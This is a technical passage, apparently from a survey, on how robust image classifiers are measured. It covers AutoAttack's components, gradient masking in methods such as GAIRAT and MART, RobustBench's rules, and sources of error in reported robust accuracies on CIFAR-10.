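$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{z_r-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $r$ is the wrong class with the highest logit, and $z_{(1)},z_{(2)},\dots$ are the logits sorted from highest to lowest. The numerator is the logit of $r$ minus that of the correct class, and the denominator is the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. If the first class is correct, logits of (3, 2, 0) give a loss of (2 − 3)/(3 − 0) = −1/3, and logits of (300, 200, 0) give −100/300, which is also −1/3. Since rescaling the logits does not change the loss, it does not change the gradient either. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the network's answer is correct and becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest logit.

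The older Carlini–Wagner (CW or C&W) loss uses only DLR's numerator. It contains no probabilities, so confident predictions do not make its gradient vanish, but the loss still scales with the logits. In Croce and Hein's tests, attacks using the CW loss were weaker on some networks, leaving up to 21 points more accuracy than attacks using DLR, and they never beat DLR by more than five points.

In these tests, PGD with momentum, its most reliable step size and the cross-entropy loss left an average accuracy of 54.84% over 43 networks. APGD with the same loss left 54.00%, and APGD with DLR left 48.53%. The new step-size rule therefore lowered average accuracy by 0.84 points, and the new loss lowered it by another 5.47.

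AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which aims at one wrong class $t$ at a time:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

The denominator has to differ from the earlier one. Otherwise, if the correct class ranked first and the target third, the numerator and denominator would differ only in sign, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attack did. APGD takes 100 steps towards each of nine target classes, which are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10. Targeting all of them helps because the highest-scoring wrong class at the start is not always the easiest to reach. On a network that Ding and colleagues trained with a method called MMA, accuracy was 50.26% under the untargeted version and 41.74% under the targeted version.

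The third attack is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), also in a targeted form. It looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer, rather than raising a loss within a fixed radius. It succeeds if that change is within ε. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, moves the image towards it, and repeats the calculation from the new point. It uses the gradients of the logits rather than the probabilities, so it can still work where the cross-entropy gradient has vanished.

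Square Attack, the fourth, uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps a change only if the network's scores move closer to a mistake. It tries up to 5,000 changes per image. On CIFAR-10 it is usually the weakest of the four, but it still works on networks whose gradients are useless.

An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if all four attacks fail on it, so accuracy under AutoAttack can be lower than under any single attack. This happens when different attacks succeed on different images. One network from Wang and Zhang (2019) kept 33.61% accuracy under targeted APGD and 31.19% under FAB, but only 29.35% under AutoAttack. FAB, the strongest single attack on this network, missed 184 images that at least one of the others broke. On typical adversarially trained networks, targeted APGD alone breaks nearly all the images that AutoAttack breaks.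 The RST network kept 59.54% accuracy under targeted APGD, and the other three attacks together broke just one more image.

### What AutoAttack did to published results in 2020

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks (ones that always give the same output for the same image) from recent papers. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one network, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The exception had a published accuracy of 52.81%, obtained using a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, so the choice of attack may not fully explain every small difference.

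The collapses show which defences did not work, but the smaller losses matter more for comparing defences that do. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks in the study with a radius of 8/255, nine lost more than ten points. Among the other 16, the change ranged from a gain of 0.03 points to a loss of 5.74, with a median loss of about 2.9. That median is about twice the 1.44 points that AWP adds to plain adversarial training in its own paper. A new method tested with PGD could therefore appear to beat an older one tested with AutoAttack without being any more robust.

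The individual attacks sometimes give very different robust accuracies for the same network. The table shows the ResNet-18 from Atzmon and colleagues, a ResNet-110 that Pang and colleagues (2020) trained without adversarial examples, and a DenseNet-121 (another type of image classifier) from Xiao and colleagues (2020). All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AA | Published |
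|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The two versions of APGD use the same step-size rule and the same radius. On the first network, accuracy is 89.48% under one version and 0% under the other. On the second, the two accuracies differ by 38.51 points. The third network contains a function with sudden jumps, so its gradients are of little use for predicting its output a short distance away. On that network, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was the most effective of the four attacks.

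Across all 49 networks, targeted APGD was the most dependable component, never more than 12 points behind the best attack. APGD on the cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind, Square Attack up to 70, and FAB up to 59.

### Gradient masking

The networks in the table are examples of gradient masking, which means that harmful changes exist within the allowed range but the gradient does not lead the attack to them. Rounding, sudden jumps and randomness inside a network can cause this.

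*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a subtler form in which the gradients are neither zero nor random. An attack can close the gap between two logits by raising the wrong one or lowering the correct one, but these may require opposite changes to the image. The attack then moves in the direction with the larger gradient, even if only the other would succeed. In the paper's example, the input is the single number 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 2. The combined gradient leads to +2, where the answer is still correct, although moving to −2 would have changed it.

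Ma and colleagues suspected that one cause of masking was label smoothing, which trains a network to leave some probability for the wrong classes instead of giving 100% to the correct one. They adversarially trained a WRN-34-10 with and without it, then attacked both versions with PGD and with an attack of their own, which first works on two logits one at a time and then on the difference between them. Label smoothing raised the accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but under the other attack the accuracy went from 44.70% to 44.54%. Label smoothing had therefore improved the PGD result without making the network more robust, which is good evidence that an ordinary training choice can cause masking unintentionally.

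Researchers use several checks for masking, and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) applies the main ones:

- Accuracy should fall to zero as the radius grows, because a large enough change can turn any image into another.
- Attacks that use gradients should do better than attacks that do not, because they have more information.
- Accuracy should not fall much further when the attacker rescales the logits.

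A network that fails a check probably has masked gradients. Passing is weaker evidence, since imbalanced gradients can escape the usual tests.

### How the attack changes the ranking

Jia and colleagues tested ten methods on WRN-34-10 with several attacks of radius 8/255, including three methods not yet covered here. FAT (friendly adversarial training) uses milder attacks during training, and LBGAT guides training with the logits of a network trained on unaltered images. GAIRAT, from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), gives more weight to training images that an attack can easily push into a wrong class. The table lists the methods by accuracy under PGD-20, and the last column shows the difference between accuracy under PGD-20 and under AutoAttack.

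| Method | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-50 (%) | C&W (%) | AA (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AWP | 60.16 | 59.79 | 58.22 | 55.52 | 4.64 |
| GAIRAT | 59.54 | 58.74 | 45.57 | 40.30 | 19.24 |
| MART | 58.56 | 58.06 | 54.58 | 51.10 | 7.46 |
| AWP | 58.13 | 57.92 | 56.03 | 53.90 | 4.23 |
| LAS-TRADES | 57.07 | 56.80 | 55.45 | 54.15 | 2.92 |
| LAS-PGD-AT | 56.49 | 56.12 | 55.73 | 53.58 | 2.91 |
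| TRADES | 56.10 | 55.90 | 53.87 | 53.40 | 2.70 |
| PGD-AT | 55.08 | 54.88 | 53.91 | 51.69 | 3.39 |
| LBGAT | 54.66 | 54.30 | 54.29 | 52.23 | 2.43 |
| FAT | 49.86 | 48.79 | 48.65 | 47.48 | 2.38 |

GAIRAT drops from second place under PGD-20 to last under AutoAttack. MART leads AWP by 0.43 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 2.80 under AutoAttack. MART is 3.48 points better than plain adversarial training under PGD-20 but 0.59 points worse under AutoAttack.

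The ten methods form 45 pairs, and 16 of these change order between PGD-20 and AutoAttack. Of those 16 pairs, 14 include GAIRAT or MART. Among the other eight methods, only two of the 28 pairs change order. PGD-20 thus ranks most of these methods much as AutoAttack does, but readers can't tell from the PGD-20 accuracies which methods it misranks.

Adding more steps to PGD makes little difference. Going from 20 to 50 steps lowers no method's accuracy by more than 1.07 points. Switching from PGD-20 to C&W lowers MART's accuracy by 3.98 points and GAIRAT's by 13.97, more than half of each method's total drop.

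The attack radius can also change how methods rank. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) trained WRN-34-10 three times with each of several methods, using a radius of 8/255. Under AutoAttack with the same radius, MART averaged 50.4% and plain adversarial training 51.9%. When the attack radius was 16/255, MART was ahead, at about 17% versus 15.3%.

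### Why GAIRAT and MART lose more

The same training runs confirm that such large losses also occur in networks other than those Jia and colleagues tested. The next table gives Kanai and colleagues' averages for five methods. MAIL and EWAT, like GAIRAT, give training images different weights. The SPSA attack estimates a direction from the network's outputs without using its gradients. The margin is the average lead of the correct logit over the highest wrong one on attacked training images.

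| Method | PGD-100 (%) | CW, 100 steps (%) | SPSA (%) | AA (%) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 55.1 | 54.0 | 60.8 | 51.9 | 6.96 |
| EWAT | 54.5 | 53.8 | 60.7 | 51.6 | 5.69 |
| MART | 57.2 | 52.1 | 57.8 | 50.4 | 5.65 |
| MAIL | 56.0 | 45.7 | 53.0 | 43.3 | 0.20 |
| GAIRAT | 62.9 | 44.4 | 52.1 | 41.8 | 0.72 |

For GAIRAT, the evidence of gradient masking is strong. SPSA has less information than PGD, yet it lowers GAIRAT's accuracy by 10.8 points more. GAIRAT also fails the test of rescaled logits. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), Hitaj, Masi and colleagues retrained it on a WRN-32-10 and multiplied the logits by ten during the attack. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 43.89%, compared with 53.76% in GAIRAT's own paper. The same rescaling weakened the attack against plain adversarial training, where accuracy rose from 46.73%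 to 52.61%. They also found that even 200 steps with a very small step size hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. A better step-size rule does not help much either. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021), which introduced MAIL, reports that GAIRAT did well under both PGD and APGD but poorly under CW and AutoAttack, so the attack's weak point is the cross-entropy loss.

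It is less certain why the cross-entropy misleads the attack. Hitaj and colleagues think that multiplying the logits restores gradients that had vanished, citing Croce and Hein's experiment with rescaled logits. But Croce and Hein divided the logits, and multiplying them makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish sooner. The small margins suggest a different explanation. A margin of 0.72 means that the correct class is only about twice as probable as the most probable wrong class, while a margin of 6.96 makes it about a thousand times as probable. GAIRAT's predictions are therefore far from confident, and several wrong classes may have similar weights in the gradient. PGD would then push towards all of them at once and reach none. Multiplying the logits by ten would concentrate the attack on the most probable wrong class, as in the example with logits of (3, 2, 0).

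Kanai and colleagues also found that GAIRAT and MAIL have the smallest cross-entropy gradients of the methods they tested, and they think this is why both do well under PGD. Small gradients alone should not stop an attack that uses only their signs, but they would be consistent with the pushes towards different classes partly cancelling out.

The small margins themselves probably come from the weighting. GAIRAT counts how many of ten PGD steps an image withstands before the network gets it wrong, and calls this number $\kappa$. The weight of the image in the training loss, before a rescaling that makes the average weight 1, is

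$$w=\tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\!\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/10)\big)\Big].$$

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) gives $\lambda=-1$ for GAIRAT. With this value, an image that the network gets wrong from the start has a weight of 0.9997, while one that withstands all ten attack steps has a weight of 0.000006 and so has practically no influence on training. Kanai and colleagues argue that the problem with GAIRAT is that this weighting lets the margins of the easy images shrink without increasing those of the difficult ones.

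Two other methods support this account. EWAT also weights some images more than others, but its loss gives every image a weight of at least 1, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is within 0.3 points of that of plain adversarial training. The method of Fakorede and colleagues also has a lower limit on the weights, and they report that it beats GAIRAT and MAIL under the stronger attacks. The damage therefore seems to come from weights close to zero rather than from unequal weights in general. However, these methods also differ in other ways, and a proper test would change only the lower limit.

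MART differs from GAIRAT, although Kanai and colleagues group them together. Its accuracy is slightly higher under SPSA than under PGD-100, so it passes the check that GAIRAT fails. Between PGD-100 and AutoAttack, MART loses 6.8 points and EWAT only 2.9. Small margins do not explain MART's loss, because its average margin is almost the same as EWAT's (5.65 and 5.69). MART's cross-entropy term also gives every image the same weight, and only its penalty on changed predictions varies from image to image.

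Cross-entropy is nevertheless a poor loss for attacking MART. Switching from PGD-100 to the CW loss lowers MART's accuracy by 5.1 points, compared with 1.1 for plain adversarial training. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in the MART and TRADES networks released by their inventors. MART's accuracy fell from 55.84% under PGD to 52.90% under APGD with untargeted DLR and 50.94% under AutoAttack, while that of TRADES fell from 54.98% to 53.66% and 52.54%. They also measured more gradient imbalance in MART than in two networks that they classed as affected by the problem. They did not class MART as affected, because their new attack lowered its accuracy by only 1.40 points more than the best existing single attack, below their threshold of two points.

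Kim and colleagues (2021), whose work Kanai and colleagues discuss, blame high entropy, meaning that MART and GAIRAT spread probability over many classes. For MART, this could follow from the margin term in its loss, which favours an even spread over the wrong classes. A cross-entropy attack would then push the input towards all of them at once. Researchers could test this conjecture by training MART without the margin term and checking whether the gap between PGD and AutoAttack narrows. The explanation would also have to account for differences between datasets. In Kanai and colleagues' experiments with a PreAct ResNet-18, MART was 1.1 points below plain adversarial training under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but 1.3 points above it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

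## If two papers both report AutoAttack, did they run the same test?

Two papers that both report AutoAttack may not have run the same test. AutoAttack fixes the settings of its four attacks, but papers use the name for several versions of the test, and they run it on different numbers of images and with slightly different radii. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, these choices can change the result by a few tenths of a point to several points. AutoAttack's own errors on such networks seem smaller, since stronger attacks have usually lowered the measured accuracy by about a tenth of a point or less.

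### Versions that share the name

Croce and Hein's code documentation, *AutoAttack* (2020), lists four versions of the attack that users can choose from. The table shows what each one runs on CIFAR-10.

| Version | APGD | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 1 run with cross-entropy, 9 targeted runs with DLR | 9 targeted runs | 5,000 tries |
| plus | 5 runs with cross-entropy, 5 untargeted and 9 targeted runs with DLR | 5 untargeted and 9 targeted runs | 5,000 tries |
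| rand | 1 run with cross-entropy, 1 untargeted run with DLR | none | none |
| custom | the user's choice | the user's choice | the user's choice |

The plus version contains everything in the standard version, so apart from chance it cannot give a higher accuracy. A paper that uses the plus version therefore tests its method more strictly than one that uses the standard version.

The rand version is for networks with random components, whose gradient changes each time it is computed, so the attack averages 20 gradients at every step. On an ordinary network all 20 are identical and averaging has no effect. The rand version also lacks targeted attacks, FAB and Square Attack, which can change the result a great deal. On the MMA network mentioned earlier, targeted APGD left accuracy 8.5 points lower than untargeted APGD did.

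The standard version has also changed. Until August 2020, it used the untargeted forms of DLR and FAB, so results from the first half of that year may come from a weaker test. Results from the current version can also vary slightly between runs, because each run uses new random seeds unless the user fixes them.

When two teams run the same test on the same network, their results agree closely. Croce and Hein list the accuracy each paper reported alongside their own measurement with the standard version of AutoAttack. For nine networks, the two figures are within 0.01 percentage points, probably because those papers had already used AutoAttack. One of the nine is TRADES-AWP, at 56.17%. MART's WRN-28-10 had a reported accuracy of 65.04% but an AutoAttack accuracy of 56.29%.

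### Fewer images and shorter attacks

Running AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images takes a lot of compute for large networks, so some researchers use a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) used a fixed 25% of the images, left out FAB, and ran the other gradient attacks for 40 steps instead of 100. Wang estimates that the resulting accuracies are about 0.5% above those on RobustBench, and argues that this does not affect comparisons because every network was tested the same way.

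The next table compares Wang's figures for four published networks with the full results on RobustBench. The network in 43rd place is the WRN-70-16 trained with LAS-AWP. All figures are percentages.

| RobustBench rank | Network | Clean, RobustBench | Clean, Wang | AA, RobustBench | Robust, Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 93.68 | 93.7 | 73.71 | 74.1 |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 93.25 | 93.4 | 70.69 | 71.3 |
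| 9 | WRN-28-10 | 92.16 | 92.9 | 67.73 | 67.7 |
| 43 | WRN-70-16 | 85.66 | 85.3 | 57.61 | 58.0 |

The excess in robust accuracy is not constant. It ranges from about zero to 0.6 points. Clean accuracy differs too, by up to 0.7 points in either direction, although it involves no attack. The likely reason is the choice of images. If a researcher draws $m$ of the 10,000 test images at random, and the accuracy on the full set is $R$, the result has a standard error of

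$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{m}\Big(1-\frac{m}{10{,}000}\Big)}.$$

For an accuracy of 55% and 2,500 images, the standard error is 0.86 points, so about 95% of such samples would give an accuracy within 1.7 points of the result on the full test set. The differences in the table are well inside that range, so we can't tell from them how much of the excess comes from the weaker attack.

Using the same images for every network helps, because all networks face the same easy and difficult cases. But if two networks have different outcomes on 10% of the images, the standard error of the gap between their accuracies is still about 0.55 points with 2,500 images, which is as large as many claimed improvements.

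Some papers use smaller samples. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, ran AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images to test face-recognition networks. On CIFAR-10, a sample of that size would give an uncertainty of almost three percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show whether a defence collapses, but not to separate LAS-AWP from TRADES-AWP.

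Wang's method replaces a network's last layer with one that compares each image with typical examples of every class, which it calculates partly from the other images in the same batch. Wang recognises that this makes the gradients misleading, so the evaluation runs APGD on two substitute networks and tests the modified network on the resulting images. Only Square Attack targets the modified network directly. The modified LAS-AWP network had a robust accuracy of 63.6%, compared with 58.0% for the original. But the original faced a direct gradient attack, which is normally more effective than one aimed at a substitute, so part of the 5.6-point gain may reflect a weaker attack rather than a more robust network.

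### A radius of 0.031 instead of 8/255

A radius of 8/255 is about 0.03137, but several early papers used 0.031, which is 1.2% smaller. RobustBench keeps the original paper's radius for seven of its CIFAR-10 entries, including TRADES and GAIRAT, and notes this beside each one.

The effect of the smaller radius can be estimated from results in earlier sections. In the LAS-AT paper, plain adversarial training has 85.17% clean accuracy and 51.69% robust accuracy at 8/255, an average loss of 4.2 points per 1/255. The accuracy of Kanai and colleagues' networks fell from 51.9% at 8/255 to 15.3% at 16/255, or 4.6 points per 1/255. At these rates, the smaller radius should raise such a network's accuracy by about 0.4 points.

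This difference in radius is enough to change the leaderboard order. GAIRAT ranks directly above RST, with 59.64% versus 59.53%, and both entries are WRN-28-10 networks trained with extra data. Only GAIRAT was tested at the smaller radius, so RST would probably rank higher if both were tested at the same one.

The mismatch may also have spread to other papers. RobustBench lists the TRADES network with a clean accuracy of 84.92% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.08%. The AWP paper gives the same robust accuracy for TRADES but a clean accuracy of 84.65%. This could be a coincidence, but the AWP paper may have taken the robust accuracy from the leaderboard, where it was measured at the smaller radius.

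Some differences in radius are much larger. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses "the standard AutoAttack configuration" on CIFAR-10 with ε = 7. If this means 7/255, a plain adversarially trained network would have a robust accuracy roughly four points higher than at the usual radius.

### Inputs, outputs and rounding

AutoAttack requires images with values from 0 to 1. Many networks work on normalised images, in which each colour channel has had its average subtracted and been divided by its standard deviation, about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. This normalisation has to happen inside the network that AutoAttack attacks. If a researcher normalises the images beforehand, a change of 8/255 is only about 2/255 on the original scale. AutoAttack would also clip all values to between 0 and 1, which damages normalised images. The result would not measure robustness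 to the intended set of changes.

The network must also return logits. The main advantage of the DLR loss is that multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't change it, and this is no longer true if the network returns probabilities.

Rounding can matter for similar reasons. The previous section showed how single precision rounds very small probabilities to zero. Half precision, which uses 16 bits per number to save time and memory, rounds anything below about 10⁻⁸ to zero. With logits of (30, 20, 0), the third class has a probability of about 10⁻¹³, which becomes zero in half precision but not in single precision. Ordinary adversarially trained networks should be less sensitive, because their correct logit leads by about 7 on average, which leaves the strongest wrong class with a probability near 0.001.

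Mistakes like this are easy to make and hard for outsiders to see. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, which leads to bugs or weaker attacks. Croce and colleagues mention custom input normalisation as one reason it takes so long to bring published networks into a common framework. Even RobustBench corrected its own image preparation in May 2022, though only for tests with naturally corrupted ImageNet pictures.

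### What RobustBench requires

Croce and colleagues created the RobustBench leaderboard to remove most of these differences. They run the standard version of AutoAttack on each network themselves. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the weights, which may remain private. A team can be listed temporarily based on its own AutoAttack result, but the organisers label the entry as unverified and may delete it if they never receive the weights.

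The rules also exclude three kinds of network on which standard attacks tend to fail:

- Networks whose gradient is zero for most inputs, for example because they first round the image to a few levels. Gradient attacks then have nothing to follow.
- Networks with random components. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and the network may answer differently each time it sees the same image, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
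- Networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Calculating a gradient through all the steps of that problem is difficult or very expensive.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) shows why the rule on randomness is useful. The paper describes networks with extra layers in front. These networks keep their full clean accuracy and lose only a few points under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts, but an attack that replaces the misleading gradient with a better one succeeds on almost every image. Square Attack can also work against a single such network, but it fails against a randomised ensemble of them. By the paper's estimate, these ensembles come close to the record for accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, although their actual robustness is near zero.

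### The k-winners-take-all case

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a network that obeys all three rules. The DenseNet-121 from Xiao and colleagues uses k-winners-take-all, a function that keeps the *k* largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, which causes the sudden jumps described earlier.

The original paper claimed a robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. More than ten points of that drop came from Square Attack, after the three gradient attacks had run. Croce and colleagues suspected that a longer random search would find still more harmful changes, so they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack had exposed most of the overestimate, but its result was still more than twice this final accuracy.

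Because of this case, AutoAttack now warns the user if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack uses less information than they do, so it should find almost nothing they missed. If it finds more, the gradients are probably misleading and the network should be tested with an adaptive attack.

The warning is easy to apply to published results if a paper lists the accuracy left after each attack. For one network tested on ImageNet-100, *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* reports 13.08% after APGD with cross-entropy, 10.72% after targeted APGD, 10.72% after FAB and 8.94% after Square Attack. The repeated 10.72% suggests that each attack ran only on the images that had survived the earlier ones. If so, Square Attack lowered accuracy by another 1.78 points, almost nine times the threshold.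 The paper attributes the network's robustness to disrupted gradients, so an adaptive attack would be especially informative.

### When an apparent gain disappears

RobustBench ranks networks by their "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, which it lists in a separate column from the AutoAttack accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best known accuracy is lower than the AutoAttack accuracy for 16 of the 98 networks. Apart from k-winners-take-all, the networks with the largest differences are three that add a new component to an already robust network. The table gives their accuracies on RobustBench in percent.

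| Added component | Original network, AA | With component, AA | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, on RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block, on WRN-70-16 | 66.58 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

MeanSparse removes small deviations of a network's internal values from their average. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to add 1.57 points to the WRN-94-16's accuracy. But accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%, under APGD with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA leaves the network's output unchanged but replaces the troublesome component with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists 42.67% for the original network under AutoAttack, 44.78% with MeanSparse, and 42.25% with MeanSparse under APGD with BPDA.

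A simpler method was enough for the network with the neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. The attacker ran APGD on the original network and tried the resulting images on the modified one. This turned an apparent gain of 4.70 points in robust accuracy into a deficit of 2.38.

In all these cases the component improved the AutoAttack result, but a more suitable attack left no evidence of added robustness. The automatic warning would have helped in only some of them. RobustBench marks the AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable for the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all networks, but not for either MeanSparse network. The leaderboard lists the test's reliability as unknown for another 31 entries, most of them old.

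Which network counts as the most robust also depends on the column. Bunzel names the larger MeanSparse network, with 75.28%, which is correct for AutoAttack alone. By best known accuracy, the plain WRN-94-16 is first with 73.71% and MeanSparse second with 73.10%.

### How much AutoAttack misses on ordinary networks

For networks that differ from a standard ResNet only in how they were trained, the known errors are far smaller. For eleven RobustBench entries, the best known accuracy comes from combining AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class in turn. Adding MultiTargeted lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 points, with an average of about 0.05 points, or five test images. A paper that uses both attacks is therefore at a slight disadvantage against papers that use only AutoAttack, but the difference rarely matters.

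Researchers have tried many attacks on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released, and according to Croce and colleagues, the best three results were within 0.07 percentage points of one another. On CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered the leading network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one test image.

A team can also let a program choose the attacks. AutoAE, described in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022), starts with an empty set and a list of candidate attacks, each with several possible numbers of steps. At each stage, it adds the candidate that breaks the most new images per additional step. It stops when no candidate breaks any more images or when it reaches the limit on total steps.

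This rule works well because attacks overlap, so the more attacks a set already contains, the fewer new images another one can break. Liu and colleagues prove that, on the network used to build it, the resulting set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same number of steps. The guarantee does not extend to other networks, so they tested the set on those too.

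AutoAE produced one set of attacks for the usual limit on each colour value and another for a limit on the total size of the change, each using a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The sets were then run, unaltered, on 45 leading defences from RobustBench, including some for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They gave robust accuracies equal to or lower than those from existing attack sets for all but one defence, and below the best known figure for 29. A difference of one image counts as an improvement, so these 29 results do not imply that AutoAttack had been far off. None of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 entries credits AutoAE, which shows that "best known" on a leaderboard means the lowest result its organisers have accepted.

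Attacks that agree closely could still all overestimate robustness, because most of them follow gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples. Still, several teams have tried to improve on AutoAttack and gained very little on ordinary networks. MART, SEAT and LAS-AWP produce ordinary networks, since they change only the training. Training alone can also mask gradients, as it did with GAIRAT, but AutoAttack exposed the problem in that case.

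### A minimum test, or a target?

Liu and colleagues describe their attack sets as suitable "minimal tests for any new defense", and AutoAttack already has this role in practice. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still treats it as the standard tool, and researchers still compare new attacks with it, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does with BETA. The case for a fixed test is that nobody can tune it to favour their own method. RobustBench's website adds that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and "cannot be standardized by definition", because each one is designed for a particular defence.

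The objection to a fixed test is that researchers end up optimizing for it, even when they act in good faith. They try many ideas and publish those that raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and some of these will work by making AutoAttack miss adversarial examples that exist. RobustBench acknowledges this risk of "overadaptation", so it invites outside attacks.

The leaderboard's record supports both positions, for different kinds of defence. High accuracy under AutoAttack is good evidence of robustness for an ordinary network trained with a new method, but weak evidence for a network with a new component, especially one that rounds values, selects among them or adds randomness. Readers should expect a paper that proposes such a component to include an adaptive attack, even if AutoAttack gave no warning.

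The main obstacle to adaptive attacks is the expert work they require, which AI agents might reduce. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can attack published defences on their own. For each defence, the model has to produce 1,000 altered images, with the usual limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The baseline is 85.8%, the average accuracy across all the defences if the model returned the original images unaltered. The paper recommends reporting the full range of accuracies and, if a summary is needed, their average and the number of defences that fall below half their clean accuracy.

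That last criterion is coarse. With a clean accuracy of 87.74%, the smaller LAS-AWP network would count as broken only below 43.87%, about 12 points under its AutoAttack result. The benchmark is therefore better at detecting failures like k-winners-take-all than at correcting small differences. But if agents can do this work reliably, adaptive attacks would no longer be too slow for a leaderboard, and RobustBench's practical argument for relying on one fixed test would be much weaker.

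### What a place on the leaderboard compares

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 robust networks for CIFAR-10, none newer than 2024. The top network, a WRN-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The list lacks newer claims, such as Wang's 76.4% for a modified version of the same network. Wang measured that figure on a quarter of the test images, largely through substitute networks.

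The leaderboard standardises the attack, apart from the seven entries with the smaller radius. It accepts any network size, any number of training images and any training recipe that its three rules allow. SEAT has no entry, so no independent test there settles the conflict between its AutoAttack and APGD-T results. The other two running cases, MART and LAS-AT, are next to each other, followed by TRADES-AWP:

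| Rank | Method | Network | Extra data | Clean (%) | AA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | MART | WRN-28-10 | unlabelled images | 87.50 | 56.29 |
| 55 | LAS-AT | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.98 | 56.26 |
| 56 | TRADES-AWP | WRN-34-10 | none | 85.36 | 56.17 |

Only 12 test images separate the three, but MART used 500,000 additional training images and the other two used none. The LAS-AT entry is also a different network from the WRN-34-10 in its paper's table. The network in the table had a clean accuracy of 87.74% and was 0.65 points behind TRADES-AWP under AutoAttack, while the one on the leaderboard is 0.09 points ahead.

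## How much of a result comes from model size and extra data?

A larger network or more training images usually raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than a new training method does. Moving from ResNet-18 to WRN-70-16 adds about six points, and extra images typically add another six to nine on the same network. By comparison, LAS added 0.75 to 1.89 points under AutoAttack to the three training methods that Jia and colleagues combined it with.

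### Larger networks under one recipe

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained networks of three sizes with the TRADES loss and weight averaging, both with and without images from a generative model. The table gives the networks' robust accuracies in percent, measured with AutoAttack or a similar set of attacks. On these networks, the accuracies from the two tests differ by at most 0.13 points.

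| Network | No extra images | 1 million generated | 100 million generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64 | – | 58.50 |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44 | 60.73 | 63.38 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14 | 63.58 | 66.10 |

Without generated images, robust accuracy rises by 3.80 points from ResNet-18 to WRN-28-10, which has 36 million parameters. It rises another 2.70 points, to 57.14%, with WRN-70-16, which has 267 million. Size may not explain all of the second gain, because the 57.14% appears to come from the team's 2020 paper, which used a different learning-rate schedule and batch size.

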